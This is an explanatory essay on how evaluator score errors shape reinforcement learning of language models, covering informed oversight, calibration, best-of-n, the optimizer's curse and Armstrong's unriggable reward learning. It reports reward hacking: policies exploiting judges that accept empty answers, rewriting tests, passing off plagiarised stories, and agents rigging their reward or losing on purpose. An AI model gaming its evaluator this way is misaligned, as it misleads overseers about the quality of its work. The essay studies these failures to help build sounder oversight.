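# When a reward signal is unbiased given what the learner knows

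## How a model is trained on an evaluator's scores

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers of large language models use it after a much larger first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. After this first stage, a model tends to continue a question as if it were a passage from a web page. Later training, including reinforcement learning, teaches it to answer questions, solve mathematics problems and write working code.

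The results of training depend on the evaluator's scores, which are estimates of how good each answer is and can be wrong. Some errors only slow training down, while others steadily move the model away from what its developers wanted. Which effect an error has depends in large part on whether the model can predict it.

### Answers, scores and updates

The model in training is the *policy*. It takes a *prompt*, x, such as a question or a request for a short story, and gives an *answer*, y. An *evaluator* then gives the answer a numerical *score*, B(x, y), which serves as the reward in training. The *true value*, U(x, y), is how good the answer really is by the standard the trainers care about. The *score error*, e, is the score minus the true value, so it is positive when the evaluator was too generous. The score and the true value must be on the same scale. A mathematics problem has an easy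 scale, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a short story, the true value is an idealisation, roughly the mark the trainers would settle on if they knew everything relevant about the story.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model to predict those preferences. Finally, they repeatedly generate answers with the first model, called the policy, rate them with the second, and adjust the policy based on the ratings.

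A widely used algorithm for the last step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, which differ because it picks words partly at random. The evaluator scores each answer. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which gives each answer's *advantage*. It then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

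Suppose the group has eight answers, each scored 0 or 1. If only one scores 1, its advantage is about 2.5. If six score 1, each of the six has an advantage of about 0.5. A rare success on a hard prompt therefore moves the policy much more than a routine success on an easy one. The same is true when the evaluator scores an answer 1 by mistake.

Many training runs also include a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, give the usual objective, which in the notation used here is to maximise

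average of B(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where the reference model is a fixed copy for comparison, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's answers have moved from that model's, and β sets how much such movement costs. The true value U appears nowhere in this expression. It influences the training only to the extent that the score tracks it.

### Kinds of evaluator

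The most direct evaluator is a human rater who reads an answer and scores it. Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers usually collect a limited number of their judgments and train a *reward model* to imitate them. Typically, each rater sees two answers and picks the better one. The reward model learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other. It can then score millions of answers without human review.

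A language model can also judge responses using written instructions. For open-ended tasks, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for a good response. The judge assesses each criterion separately, and the training software combines the results into one number. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a single correct answer, but, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, they make training depend heavily on the judge's quality.

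When an answer can be checked mechanically, a program called a *verifier* can score it, for example by running tests on a piece of code or comparing the final number in a solution with the known one. A verifier is often reliable for what it checks, but one that checks only the final number gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented working. Wang and colleagues see a version of this problem in every kind of evaluator, because each reduces many different behaviours to a single number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score.

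### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising the score in ways that do not raise true value, or that lower it. A policy might do this mildly, by learning to write longer answers because raters like length, or blatantly, by rewriting the tests its code is supposed to pass.

How often models exploit flaws in their evaluation depends heavily on the model and the task. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 did so in 0.6% of cases, against 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers one family of models on one benchmark. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) lists several cases that outside evaluators have found in well-known models, including OpenAI's o3. More recently, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that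 the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Counts like these leave out any hacks that went unnoticed.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) shows how hacking starts. The researchers trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward, and repeated this with seven different judges. Some judges accepted certain empty or meaningless responses as correct. The original model almost never wrote such responses (19 times in 174,760 samples), so the researchers introduced them at various rates in a short round of preliminary training.

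A judge's mistake can affect training only if the policy produces the response that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied the rate at which the policy produced each kind of empty response by the rate at which the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the policy adopted an exploit, the first one it adopted had the highest product, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

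All of the exploitation happened on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward. In the control runs without planted responses, no exploitation occurred within the 300 steps of training, so the experiment is better evidence of which flaw a policy will find first than of how often policies find one.

It also shows why an evaluator's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether policies will learn to exploit it. One judge scored 0.979 on a fixed accuracy test and another scored 0.933. On the hard problems, policies learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in a single run. The more accurate judge was far more likely to accept some of the empty responses.

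### Averages given what the policy knows

What went wrong there is easier to state using a *conditional expectation*, which is the average of a quantity over only the cases that share a given piece of information. For example, the average temperature given that it is January is a conditional expectation, whereas the average over the whole year is an ordinary one.

Suppose a policy answers factual questions, working out half of its answers and guessing the other half. The worked-out answers are right 90% of the time and the guesses 50%. Both are written in the same confident prose, so the evaluator cannot tell them apart. It knows that 70% of answers like these are right, so it gives each one a score of 0.7.

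| Answers | Score | Average true value | Average score error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked out | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Guessed | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| All together | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

The evaluator's average error over all the answers is zero, and 0.7 is the best score it can give based on what it can see. But *the policy's information*, meaning everything the policy can use in choosing an answer, includes whether it did the working. Given that information, the average error is no longer zero, because the evaluator scores guesses too high and careful answers too low.

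Training on these scores does not favor working answers out over guessing, and with even a small penalty for using more computation, it favors guessing. A policy that always guesses still receives 0.7 per answer, while its true average falls to 0.5. The evaluator was unbiased at the start and now scores answers 0.2 too high on average, even though the evaluator itself has not changed.

### The question from 2016

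Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the general problem in two blog posts, *Adequate oversight* (February 2016) and *The informed oversight problem* (March 2016). He asked when an agent that tries only to get a high estimate from its overseer is making a good-faith effort to do what the overseer wants.

If the overseer knows more than the agent about what is good, the agent can do no better than to aim for the overseer's opinion. This is a reason to make the overseer smarter than the agent, but Christiano objected that an agent is unusually well informed about its own actions. The computation that led to an action is evidence about whether the action is good, and even a smarter overseer may never see that computation.

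*Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a page by the researcher Jessica Taylor on the reference site Arbital, considers a strong agent that scores the actions of a weaker one. Suppose the score is an "efficient" estimate of true value relative to the weaker agent, meaning that the weaker agent cannot predict which way the estimate will be wrong. Then, from the weaker agent's perspective, maximising the score is equivalent to maximising true value. The term "efficient" comes from the theory of financial markets, and Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines it this way for estimates.

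The equivalence holds because, if the policy cannot predict the direction of any error, each answer's expected score should equal its expected true value. The answer that looks best by one measure therefore also looks best by the other. The problem is that the weaker agent, as jessicat writes, "may think thoughts B does not", where B is the overseer.

The equivalence describes what the scores reward, not what a model will learn from them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that no training method based only on feedback about a model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. A model that reports what it believes and a model that predicts what the evaluator would accept can earn identical scores throughout training and give different answers only later, when the evaluator starts to make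 mistakes. Good scores are still useful, because scores that favour the wrong answers will put an honest model at a disadvantage even during training.

### Plagiarism

The standard example, from Christiano, is a prompt that asks for an original short story, where the trainers care a lot about originality. The evaluator reads and writes better than the policy and is more widely read. The policy takes an obscure published story, changes the names and the setting, and submits it.

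The policy needed only one source to copy a story, but to rule out copying, the evaluator would have to compare the story with everything the policy might have drawn on. If the evaluator doesn't recognise the source, it has only the text to go on, and the most sensible score is the average value of all stories that look like this one, both copied and original. That score is too high for the copy and too low for an original story of the same apparent quality. The policy's information includes which texts it drew on, so the error is predictable from that information.

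If the evaluator marked down every story that might be copied, it would lower the scores of the copy and the honest story by the same amount, and the policy would still gain nothing by being original. More intelligence helps only to the extent that it lets the evaluator work out where the story came from. Showing the evaluator the source would help much more, because even a fairly weak evaluator could spot the copying with the two texts side by side. This is sometimes feasible, for instance when the policy looked the source up and left a record. If the policy absorbed the story during earlier training and reproduces it from its parameters, there may be no record to show.

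If relying on remembered stories tends to earn a higher score, the updates described above will strengthen the habit, whether or not the policy "intends" to plagiarise or can report that it has done so.

Something close to this has happened with research proposals. In an earlier study, experts had rated proposals written by a language model as more novel than proposals written by people. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) asked 13 experts to assume plagiarism and look for it in 50 AI-written research documents, most of them newly generated with a slightly modified version of the earlier study's software. The experts found uncredited copying or heavy borrowing from existing papers in 12 of the 50 (24%), and those papers' authors confirmed it. The figure rises to 36% if it includes cases where the original authors could not be reached. The confirmed cases included two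 of the four sample proposals published in the earlier study.

These experts knew their fields well, but finding the copying still took a deliberate search. The software's own plagiarism check had passed the worst cases. Nobody had trained the model to score well on novelty, so this is evidence that evaluators overrate copied work, not that a model learned to exploit this. Such training would probably make the problem worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when developers optimise AI systems against human review, the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch.

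An evaluator can avoid this even if it misjudges individual answers badly, as long as the policy cannot tell beforehand which answers the evaluator will overrate and which it will underrate. The evaluator needs only the part of the policy's information that bears on how good the answer is. The condition is that, given everything the policy knows or can work out, the score should not differ from the answer's true value in any direction the policy could predict.

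## Write down the condition

In symbols, a score is unbiased relative to the policy when

E[B(x, y) − U(x, y) | I, y] = 0 for every answer y open to the policy.

E means an average and the vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the average score error over all cases in which the policy has the information I, which includes the prompt, and gives the answer y. The average is taken over whatever I and y do not determine, such as what the evaluator will notice and any randomness in its scoring.

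Given I, let b(y) be the expected score of answer y and u(y) its expected true value. The condition is that b(y) = u(y) for every y, so the same answer maximizes both, which proves the equivalence described earlier. The difference between any two answers is also the same under b and u, which is useful if the policy has to weigh a better answer against the extra computation it requires.

The answers "open to the policy" include ones it does not currently give. Suppose a policy writes only honest summaries, which the evaluator scores correctly, but the evaluator would give full marks to a summary with invented quotations. The average error on the policy's actual answers is zero, but a policy that seeks a high score still has a reason to start inventing quotations.

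Individual errors can still be large. Arbital gives the example of a superintelligent system estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Its estimate may be wrong, but people should not be able to predict that it will be 10% too high, because the system could use the same reasoning to correct the estimate.

### Weaker versions

Real evaluators will rarely meet the condition exactly, so it helps to know what a small violation costs. Let y* be the answer with the highest expected true value, ŷ the answer with the highest expected score, and d(y) = b(y) − u(y) the expected score error. A policy that seeks the score gives ŷ and loses

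u(y*) − u(ŷ) = [b(y*) − b(ŷ)] + d(ŷ) − d(y*) ≤ d(ŷ) − d(y*).

The inequality holds because ŷ has the highest expected score, so the term in square brackets is zero or negative. The loss is therefore at most the difference between two expected errors.

If the expected error is the same for every answer, the difference is zero and the error doesn't make the policy worse. A rater who marks every poem 0.2 too low still ranks the best poem first. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO are also unaffected, because subtracting the average score removes the shared error.

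But the error has to be the same across everything the policy can choose. If the policy can pick the topic of the poem, and the rater is equally harsh on all poems about war but fair to all others, the policy will learn to avoid writing about war.

If the expected errors differ but all lie between −ε and ε, then d(ŷ) is at most ε and d(y*) is at least −ε, so the policy loses at most 2ε. In the earlier example, the errors were −0.2 for worked-out answers and +0.2 for guessed ones, and a policy that switches from working out to guessing loses 0.4, the full 2ε. The 2ε limit is guaranteed only if the bound on errors holds for every available answer, because a single badly overrated answer can become ŷ.

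### An evaluator that knows more

Christiano offered a Bayesian model in which an evaluator meets the condition exactly. The policy and the evaluator start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities for every way the world might be. Each then receives some information. The evaluator's information, J, is strictly finer than the policy's: it includes all of I and something more. The evaluator gives each answer its expected true value given J. Then

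E[B | I, y] = E[ E[U | J, y] | I, y ] = E[U | I, y].

The last step is the law of iterated expectations. Averaging the true value within each small group of cases, and then over the small groups that make up a larger one, gives the average for the larger group.

For example, suppose a user's program keeps crashing, and the policy can suggest either a rewrite or a workaround. The fault is in either the database or the network, and the user has either the new or the old version of the software, so there are four equally likely situations, or "worlds". The policy knows where the fault is because it has read the error log, but it doesn't know which version the user has. The workaround is worth 0.5 in every world.

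| World | Fault | Version | True value of rewrite | Score from an evaluator with finer information | Score from an evaluator that sees only the version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Database | New | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Database | Old | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Network | New | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Network | Old | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The evaluator with finer information reads the log and, when the fault is in the database, also checks the version. For network faults it gives the rewrite 0.3, which is 0.3 too low in world 3 and 0.3 too high in world 4. The policy's information doesn't distinguish those worlds, so the errors cancel in expectation. Given that information, the rewrite's expected score is 0.6 for a database fault and 0.3 for a network fault, and these are also its expected true values. The policy correctly suggests the rewrite for database faults and the workaround for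 network faults.

The other evaluator sees the version, which is hidden from the policy, but not the log, which the policy can see. Given what the policy can see, the rewrite's expected score is 0.45, the average of 0.8 and 0.1, whatever the log contains. The policy therefore always suggests the workaround, and loses 0.1 whenever the fault is in the database.

Finer information is no longer enough if the priors differ. Suppose the first evaluator's prior wrongly puts 90% of users on the new version. For network faults, it now scores the rewrite at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, higher than the workaround. A policy with the correct prior expects a true value of only 0.3, so it can predict an error of +0.24 and raise its score by suggesting the worse fix. A wrong prior can distort the scores less when the evaluator knows more. The scores for database faults, for example, do not change, because the evaluator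 checks the version in those cases.

If instead 90% of users do have the new version and the policy wrongly estimates half, the evaluator's scores are still wrong by the policy's estimate, but they are right on average. Training would then correctly push the policy towards the rewrite. For a model in training, the averages should be taken over the cases that actually occur, because the updates depend on the scores the evaluator actually gives.

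The model also assumes that both sides work out everything their information implies. jessicat gives a case where this is unrealistic, using a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. An answer is valuable if it is the function's output for some input with a particular beginning. An ideal Bayesian evaluator would know whether an answer is valuable, because that is a mathematical fact, but a real evaluator may be unable to find out, even if it is smarter than the policy.

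### Calibrated scores

Unbiased scores are a sufficient guide for a policy that chooses an answer before seeing its score. Developers often also use scores to choose among finished answers, and for this they need a stricter condition. Scores are *calibrated given the policy's information* when

E[U | B, I, y] = B.

Among answers that score 0.7, the average true value must be 0.7, and the same must hold within any group of cases that the policy can tell apart from the rest. Multicalibration is a more practical version that requires this only for groups that a chosen class of tests can pick out.

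Calibration implies the unbiased condition. If we average both sides of the calibration equation over the possible scores, given I and y, the left side becomes E[U | I, y] and the right side becomes E[B | I, y]. In Christiano's model, the evaluator with finer information is also calibrated, because each of its scores is the average true value given all its information.

The reverse does not hold. Suppose a policy can write plain or showy answers. A plain answer is worth 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the evaluator always scores it correctly. A showy answer is always worth 0.3, but the evaluator gives it 1.3 or −0.7 with equal chance. The average score of a showy answer is 0.3, so the scores are unbiased for both kinds. They are not calibrated, because an answer that scores 1.3 is worth only 0.3.

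A policy that has to choose a kind of answer beforehand compares 0.5 with 0.3 and rightly picks plain. Now suppose it writes several answers, half of them plain on average, and the developers keep whichever scores highest.

| Answers written | Average score of the answer kept | Average true value of the answer kept | Average true value if showy answers always scored 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
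| 3 | 1.04 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 1.27 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 1.30 | 0.31 | 0.99 |

With enough answers, at least one is almost certain to be a showy answer that scores 1.3 and beats every plain one. The true value peaks at three answers and then falls, although the score keeps rising. With calibrated scores, more answers would always help.

Whoever keeps the top-scoring answer has seen the scores, so B is part of the information behind the choice. Adding B to I in the unbiased condition gives E[B − U | B, I, y] = 0. This is the same as E[U | B, I, y] = B, which is the condition for calibration.

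### Best-of-n and the optimizer's curse

Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, describe it as the simplest and most widely used way to improve a finished model's answers. In their experiments with several language models and sets of questions, it made the results worse once n passed a critical point. They cite a proof that the loss can grow with the square root of n in bad cases. The 2ε limit for a policy that chooses in advance does not depend on the number of answers.

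Decision analysts call the underlying effect the *optimizer's curse*, a name from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example, in which three options are all worth zero and someone estimates each with an error that has mean zero and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that much. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2, according to Luke Muehlhauser's summary, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

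The estimates in that illustration are unbiased in the usual statistical sense: given an option's true value, the average estimate equals it, or E[B | U] = U. Calibration reverses the roles and requires E[U | B] = B. A score can satisfy both only if it is never wrong. The average squared error is

E[(B − U)²] = E[B²] − 2E[BU] + E[U²].

The first property makes E[BU] equal to E[U²], and the second makes it equal to E[B²], so together they make the expression zero. An evaluator that makes mistakes therefore cannot have both properties, and calibration is the one to keep when choosing among scored answers. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which pulls high estimates down.

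In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in language models that revise their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, and the software kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final instruction's score on that set exceeded its accuracy on other questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

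Hu and Tang also show that the effect can occur with a single candidate. Suppose a change makes a system worse by one unit and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one unit. If developers keep such changes only when they appear to help, the measurements of the kept changes will be about 1.5 units too high on average.

Correcting the estimates made them much more accurate but did not make the final instructions reliably better. In one check with 16 questions, the winners' measured advantages were 5.0 points too high on average, and the correction brought them within 0.6 points. But over whole runs, none of the more careful rules Hu and Tang tried beat keeping whatever scored higher. This may be partly because pulling all the estimates towards the same average by the same proportion leaves their order unchanged. The order changes when some answers have much noisier scores than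 others, as the showy ones do.

### What a fixed evaluator reveals over time

During training, the policy receives many scores and can learn from them how the evaluator behaves. A reward model with fixed parameters always gives the same score to the same prompt and answer. Its errors follow from features of the text, even though they may look random at first.

Suppose the evaluator gives a showy answer 1.3 if it opens with a question and −0.7 otherwise. A policy that does not know this rule expects a showy answer to score 0.3, which is also its true value. Once the policy learns the rule in training, it can predict an error of +1 for a showy answer that opens with a question. The scores have not changed, but they are no longer unbiased given what the policy knows.

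If this continues until the policy can predict every score, B(x, y) becomes part of I, and averaging over what the policy does not know leaves it unchanged. The condition then reads

B(x, y) = E[U(x, y) | I, y].

To be unbiased, a fixed evaluator's score must equal the policy's own best estimate of the true value. If the policy has learned from its earlier training on text that opening with a question does not improve an answer, an evaluator that rewards such openings fails this condition. An evaluator that keeps learning could correct the error once it was discovered, as in Arbital's example of the star, but a frozen reward model cannot.

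The self-revising models that Hu and Tang studied also had a fixed evaluator, because the software reused the same questions in every round. With 16 questions, the measured gains of the rewrites kept in the first round were too high by 9.1 points on average. After 11 to 20 rounds, the total overstatement had reached 13.6 points, much less than if every round had added another 9. This may be because an instruction whose score is partly due to luck is harder for the next candidate to beat.

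A policy cannot learn to predict every score completely. If the evaluator has fresh information about each prompt, such as a hidden answer key, part of the score stays unpredictable, and errors in that part can still cancel out.

### The condition for a single update

The terms "knowledge" and "choice" are convenient for describing a policy that deliberately seeks the highest score, but training works by adjusting parameters. We can also state the condition in terms of those adjustments alone.

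Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and ∇ for the list of rates at which a quantity changes as each parameter changes. The average score on a prompt is the sum of π(y|x) B(x, y) over all answers. Because ∇π = π ∇log π, the rates of change of this average are

E[B ∇log π(y|x)],

where the average is over the policy's own answers. Basic policy-gradient training moves the parameters in this direction. Since B = U + e, the expected update has two parts:

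E[B ∇log π(y|x)] = E[U ∇log π(y|x)] + E[e ∇log π(y|x)].

The first part is the update that training on the true value would produce. The expected update is therefore right when

E[e ∇log π(y|x)] = 0.

The score error must be uncorrelated with every direction in which the parameters can shift the policy's answers. An error that is the same for all answers to a prompt meets this condition, because the average of ∇log π is always zero. That average is zero because the answers' probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one lowers others.

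If the average error is zero for each answer given everything that ∇log π depends on, the gradient version holds too. The reverse is not true, because the gradient version is only one equation per parameter, for the current policy. It can hold because errors on different answers happen to cancel, and it may stop holding after the next update.

Suppose, for example, that the policy has one parameter for how often it writes showy answers and another for how often those open with a question, and that both proportions start at 0.5. Showy answers average 0.3 and plain ones 0.5, so the first parameter moves towards plain answers with a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. The second moves towards opening with a question with a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.25, where 2 is the difference between the two possible scores. The second movement is entirely error, because the opening doesn't affect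 the true value.

The wrong push is five times as strong as the right one. Once more than 60% of showy answers open with a question, their average score passes 0.5 and the first parameter also reverses direction. The policy ends up writing showy answers that score 1.3 and are worth 0.3. This can happen without any prior information about the evaluator's rule, as long as the policy has parameters that can change how its answers open.

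These pushes are weaker when the behaviour is rare. If only one answer in a thousand were showy, the push towards opening with a question would be 0.0005. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves that, in a simplified model of policy-gradient training, wrong scores on answers that are improbable enough at the start have a negligible effect over a given period of training. For longer training, the answers have to be rarer at the start.

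They also prove that some errors help. Suppose the policy often gives mediocre answers and only rarely excellent ones. Even with perfect scores, training can settle on the mediocre answers for a very long time, because they are better than average and much more common. An evaluator that scores them too low prevents this and can speed up progress. The gradient condition therefore guarantees the same expected update as the true value, but training on the true value is not always the fastest way to reach good answers.

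GRPO complicates this a little because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Errors in the scores also affect the standard deviation, so even errors that average out can change the size of the updates and sometimes their average direction. A method that trains only on the top-scoring answers has a bigger problem, because it selects by score, as best-of-n does, and so needs calibrated scores.

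### Armstrong's unbiased learning process

Stuart Armstrong used "unbiased" for a different property. Armstrong's agents do not know which of several reward functions to maximise, and learn this from observations such as a person's replies. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* calls the learning process unbiased if the expected probability of each reward function does not depend on how the agent behaves. The term later became "unriggable".

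*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. The reward is 10 for being a banker and 1 for being a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get the easier goal by asking the mother. If each parent is equally likely to give either reply, the choice of parent does not affect the expected goal, and the process is unriggable.

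An agent that can rig its goal may take actions that are worse by every standard it might adopt. A comment under Armstrong's post describes an assistant that can give someone heroin or ask first. If it gives the heroin, it learns from the person's delight a reward function that assigns 5 to giving and 7 to asking. If it asks, the person refuses, and it learns one that assigns −1 to giving and 1 to asking. Asking scores higher under both functions, but the assistant gets 5 by giving and only 1 by asking.

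An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that learns from a coin flip which colour it will play in a chess game, and is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the flip, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if the other colour wins. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one it is rewarded for, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward and then loses deliberately. To rule this out, Armstrong and colleagues propose a stronger property, "uninfluenceable", under which the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change.

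Armstrong's property is about whether an agent can change the target, whereas the condition on score errors takes the true value as fixed and is about whether the policy can predict how the evaluator will misjudge that value. Either can hold without the other. A frozen reward model that overrates long answers is unriggable, because the policy can't change what the model rewards, but its errors are easy to predict. Now suppose the trainers define true value as how satisfied a user is afterwards, and the evaluator measures this perfectly. The score error is then always zero, but the policy can still raise its score by persuading users to want something easier to provide.

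## Choose whose information the scores must withstand

Whether a score error is predictable depends on what information the predictor has. In the earlier example of factual questions, the scores were unbiased given what a reader sees in the finished text, but biased given the policy's information, which includes when it is guessing.

The more an observer knows, the harder the condition is to meet. By the law of iterated expectations, scores that are unbiased given everything an observer knows are also unbiased given any part of it, but the reverse need not hold. An observer who knows every answer's score and true value can predict every error exactly, so only perfect scores would pass. Trainers need scores that are unbiased given all the information the policy can use. Meeting a stricter standard takes more work and doesn't change the policy's incentives.

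Financial economists faced the same choice when they tried to say what it means for a market price to be right.

### Prices and information sets

A futures contract is an agreement to buy something, such as wheat, at a later date. Suppose its price always equals the expected price of wheat on the delivery date, given the information available so far. The economist Paul Samuelson, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965, reprinted in 2015), showed that changes in such a price are uncorrelated with earlier changes. If S is the final price of wheat and Φₜ is the information available on day t, then

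E[Pₜ₊₁ | Φₜ] = E[ E[S | Φₜ₊₁] | Φₜ ] = E[S | Φₜ] = Pₜ.

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If wheat will be worth $120 after a drought and $80 otherwise, with equal chances, the price today is $100. A weather forecast may move it to $110 or $90 tomorrow, but nobody can tell which from today's information alone. The middle step again uses the law of iterated expectations, with tomorrow's market as the evaluator that has finer information.

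Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices "fully reflect" the available information, and pointed out that nobody can test a statement this general. To make it testable, Fama took z, the return on a share minus the return that investors should expect given the information Φ, and required that E[z | Φ] = 0. Now take any trading rule that uses only Φ to decide how much to invest, and call that amount α(Φ). Its expected excess return is

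α(Φ) · E[z | Φ] = 0.

No such rule can beat the market on average, although testing this also requires the right model of expected returns. By the same algebra, if the score error averages zero given I, its product with any function of I also averages zero. A trading rule in Fama's theory corresponds to a function in a test class.

The condition concerns only the average. Early writers often also assumed that price changes are independent of one another and always have the same distribution, but Fama thought efficiency did not require this. Likewise, an evaluator's scores can be unbiased on both poems and arithmetic even if everyone knows they are much less reliable on poems.

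Fama sorted tests of market efficiency into three forms by the information they use. The table adds a rough analogy for each from model training.

| Form | Information in the market | Counterpart in training | A predictable score error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Past prices | Past scores | The judge is too generous after a run of bad answers |
| Semi-strong | Other public information, such as announcements of annual earnings | The visible transcript | Long answers score too high |
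| Strong | Private information held by some investors | The policy's internal state | Stories the policy remembers from elsewhere score too high |

In 1970, Fama found no important evidence against the first two forms and limited evidence against the third. He did not expect the full hypothesis to be literally true, and used the three forms to find the level of information at which it fails. Trainers could use the levels the same way. If an evaluator's errors are unpredictable from the transcript but predictable from the policy's internal state, the evaluator lacks information that the transcript does not show.

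The strong form matters more in training than in finance. Insiders are a small part of a stock market, and the law restricts their trading, but a policy always has inside information about its own answers. It can also use all three kinds of information at once, so passing the first two tests gives only partial protection.

In 1978, the economist Michael Jensen defined a market as efficient with respect to a given set of information if nobody can make an economic profit by trading on that information. Economic profit is what remains after all costs, so prices in an efficient market can be slightly wrong, as long as correcting them would cost a trader more than it earned.

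### Efficiency relative to another agent

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the idea into a relation between two agents. In the definition on Arbital, an agent is epistemically efficient relative to you, within some domain, if you cannot predict the direction of its errors there. The model for this definition is a heavily traded stock market, where prices sometimes turn out to have been badly wrong, but nobody can reliably predict 10% changes in large American companies' share prices a month ahead.

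Arbital separates this from *instrumental* efficiency, which means always choosing a strategy at least as good as any you can think of. An ordinary player should treat a modern chess program as instrumentally efficient and assume that its strange-looking moves are good. Markets have no equivalent, because they price companies but don't run them. A company's share price often rises when it dismisses a chief executive over a mistake that investors had recognised for years. Those investors could price in the mistake, but they had no way to profit from correcting it.

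An evaluator needs only the epistemic kind. It has to estimate the value of the answers the policy can give, but it need not be able to write better ones.

One commenter on Arbital offered a proof that a superintelligence would be efficient relative to people. It is better than people at every task, including predicting its own remaining errors, and it corrects any bias it knows about, so people cannot know of a bias it has missed.

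If we replace the superintelligence with an evaluator and the people with the policy, the first premise becomes doubtful because, as Christiano said, the policy is unusually well informed about its own answers.

Another commenter objected that efficiency means being "smarter in every way" and that few arguments about AI safety require this, but was willing to assume something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate. This suggests that how demanding the property is depends largely on the choice of predictor. For scores, the domain can also be narrow. If the policy never writes poetry, it doesn't matter whether an evaluator of computer programs is biased about poetry.

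### Where the comparison with markets fails

If a share worth $100 sells for $90, traders who notice will buy it and push the price up until the bargain disappears. A policy that exploits a frozen reward model does not correct it in this way. If the model overrates a certain kind of answer by 0.2, the error stays at 0.2 however often the policy gives that answer. Training also makes such answers more common. If they grow from 1% to 50% of the policy's answers, and the other scores are right, the average score error rises from 0.002 to 0.1.

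Traders can also profit from errors in both directions, by buying shares that are too cheap and selling those that are too expensive. But a policy stops giving answers that the evaluator underrates, so trainers who check only its current answers will never see the error.

Finally, a wrong price costs somebody money, so the person who sold the share for $90 has a reason to be more careful next time. An evaluator loses nothing by giving a bad score, so the trainers have to notice the error and pay to correct it. Using a real market as the evaluator would restore some of the incentive to be accurate. The theory of efficient markets still supplies a good definition for an ordinary evaluator, but its main reason for expecting the definition to hold is competition among traders, which an ordinary evaluator lacks.

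### Who pays for the information

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that even competition cannot make markets perfectly efficient. *A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) summarises their argument that investors would have no incentive to gather private information and trade on it if prices already reflected everything.

Suppose it costs $1,000 to find out how well a company is doing. If the share price already reflected the answer, anyone who paid for the research would lose $1,000. Nobody would do it, so the price could not reflect the answer. Prices therefore have to stay inaccurate enough for investors to earn back what they spend on research.

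Even perfectly unbiased scores can give a policy a reason to find things out. In the earlier example of the crashing program, the evaluator with finer information gave unbiased scores, and under it a policy can average 0.55 if it reads the error log but only 0.5 if it doesn't. Under the evaluator that could not see the log, reading it does not raise the policy's average score.

A trader profits from the gap between a price and the true value, and an efficient market closes that gap. A policy given unbiased scores is instead rewarded for the value of its answer, so it gains from any information that helps it choose a better one.

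The part of the argument about costs carries over better. Trainers have to pay for whatever the evaluator learns, and at some point more information will cost more than the improvement is worth. Some bias will then remain, as it does under Jensen's definition.

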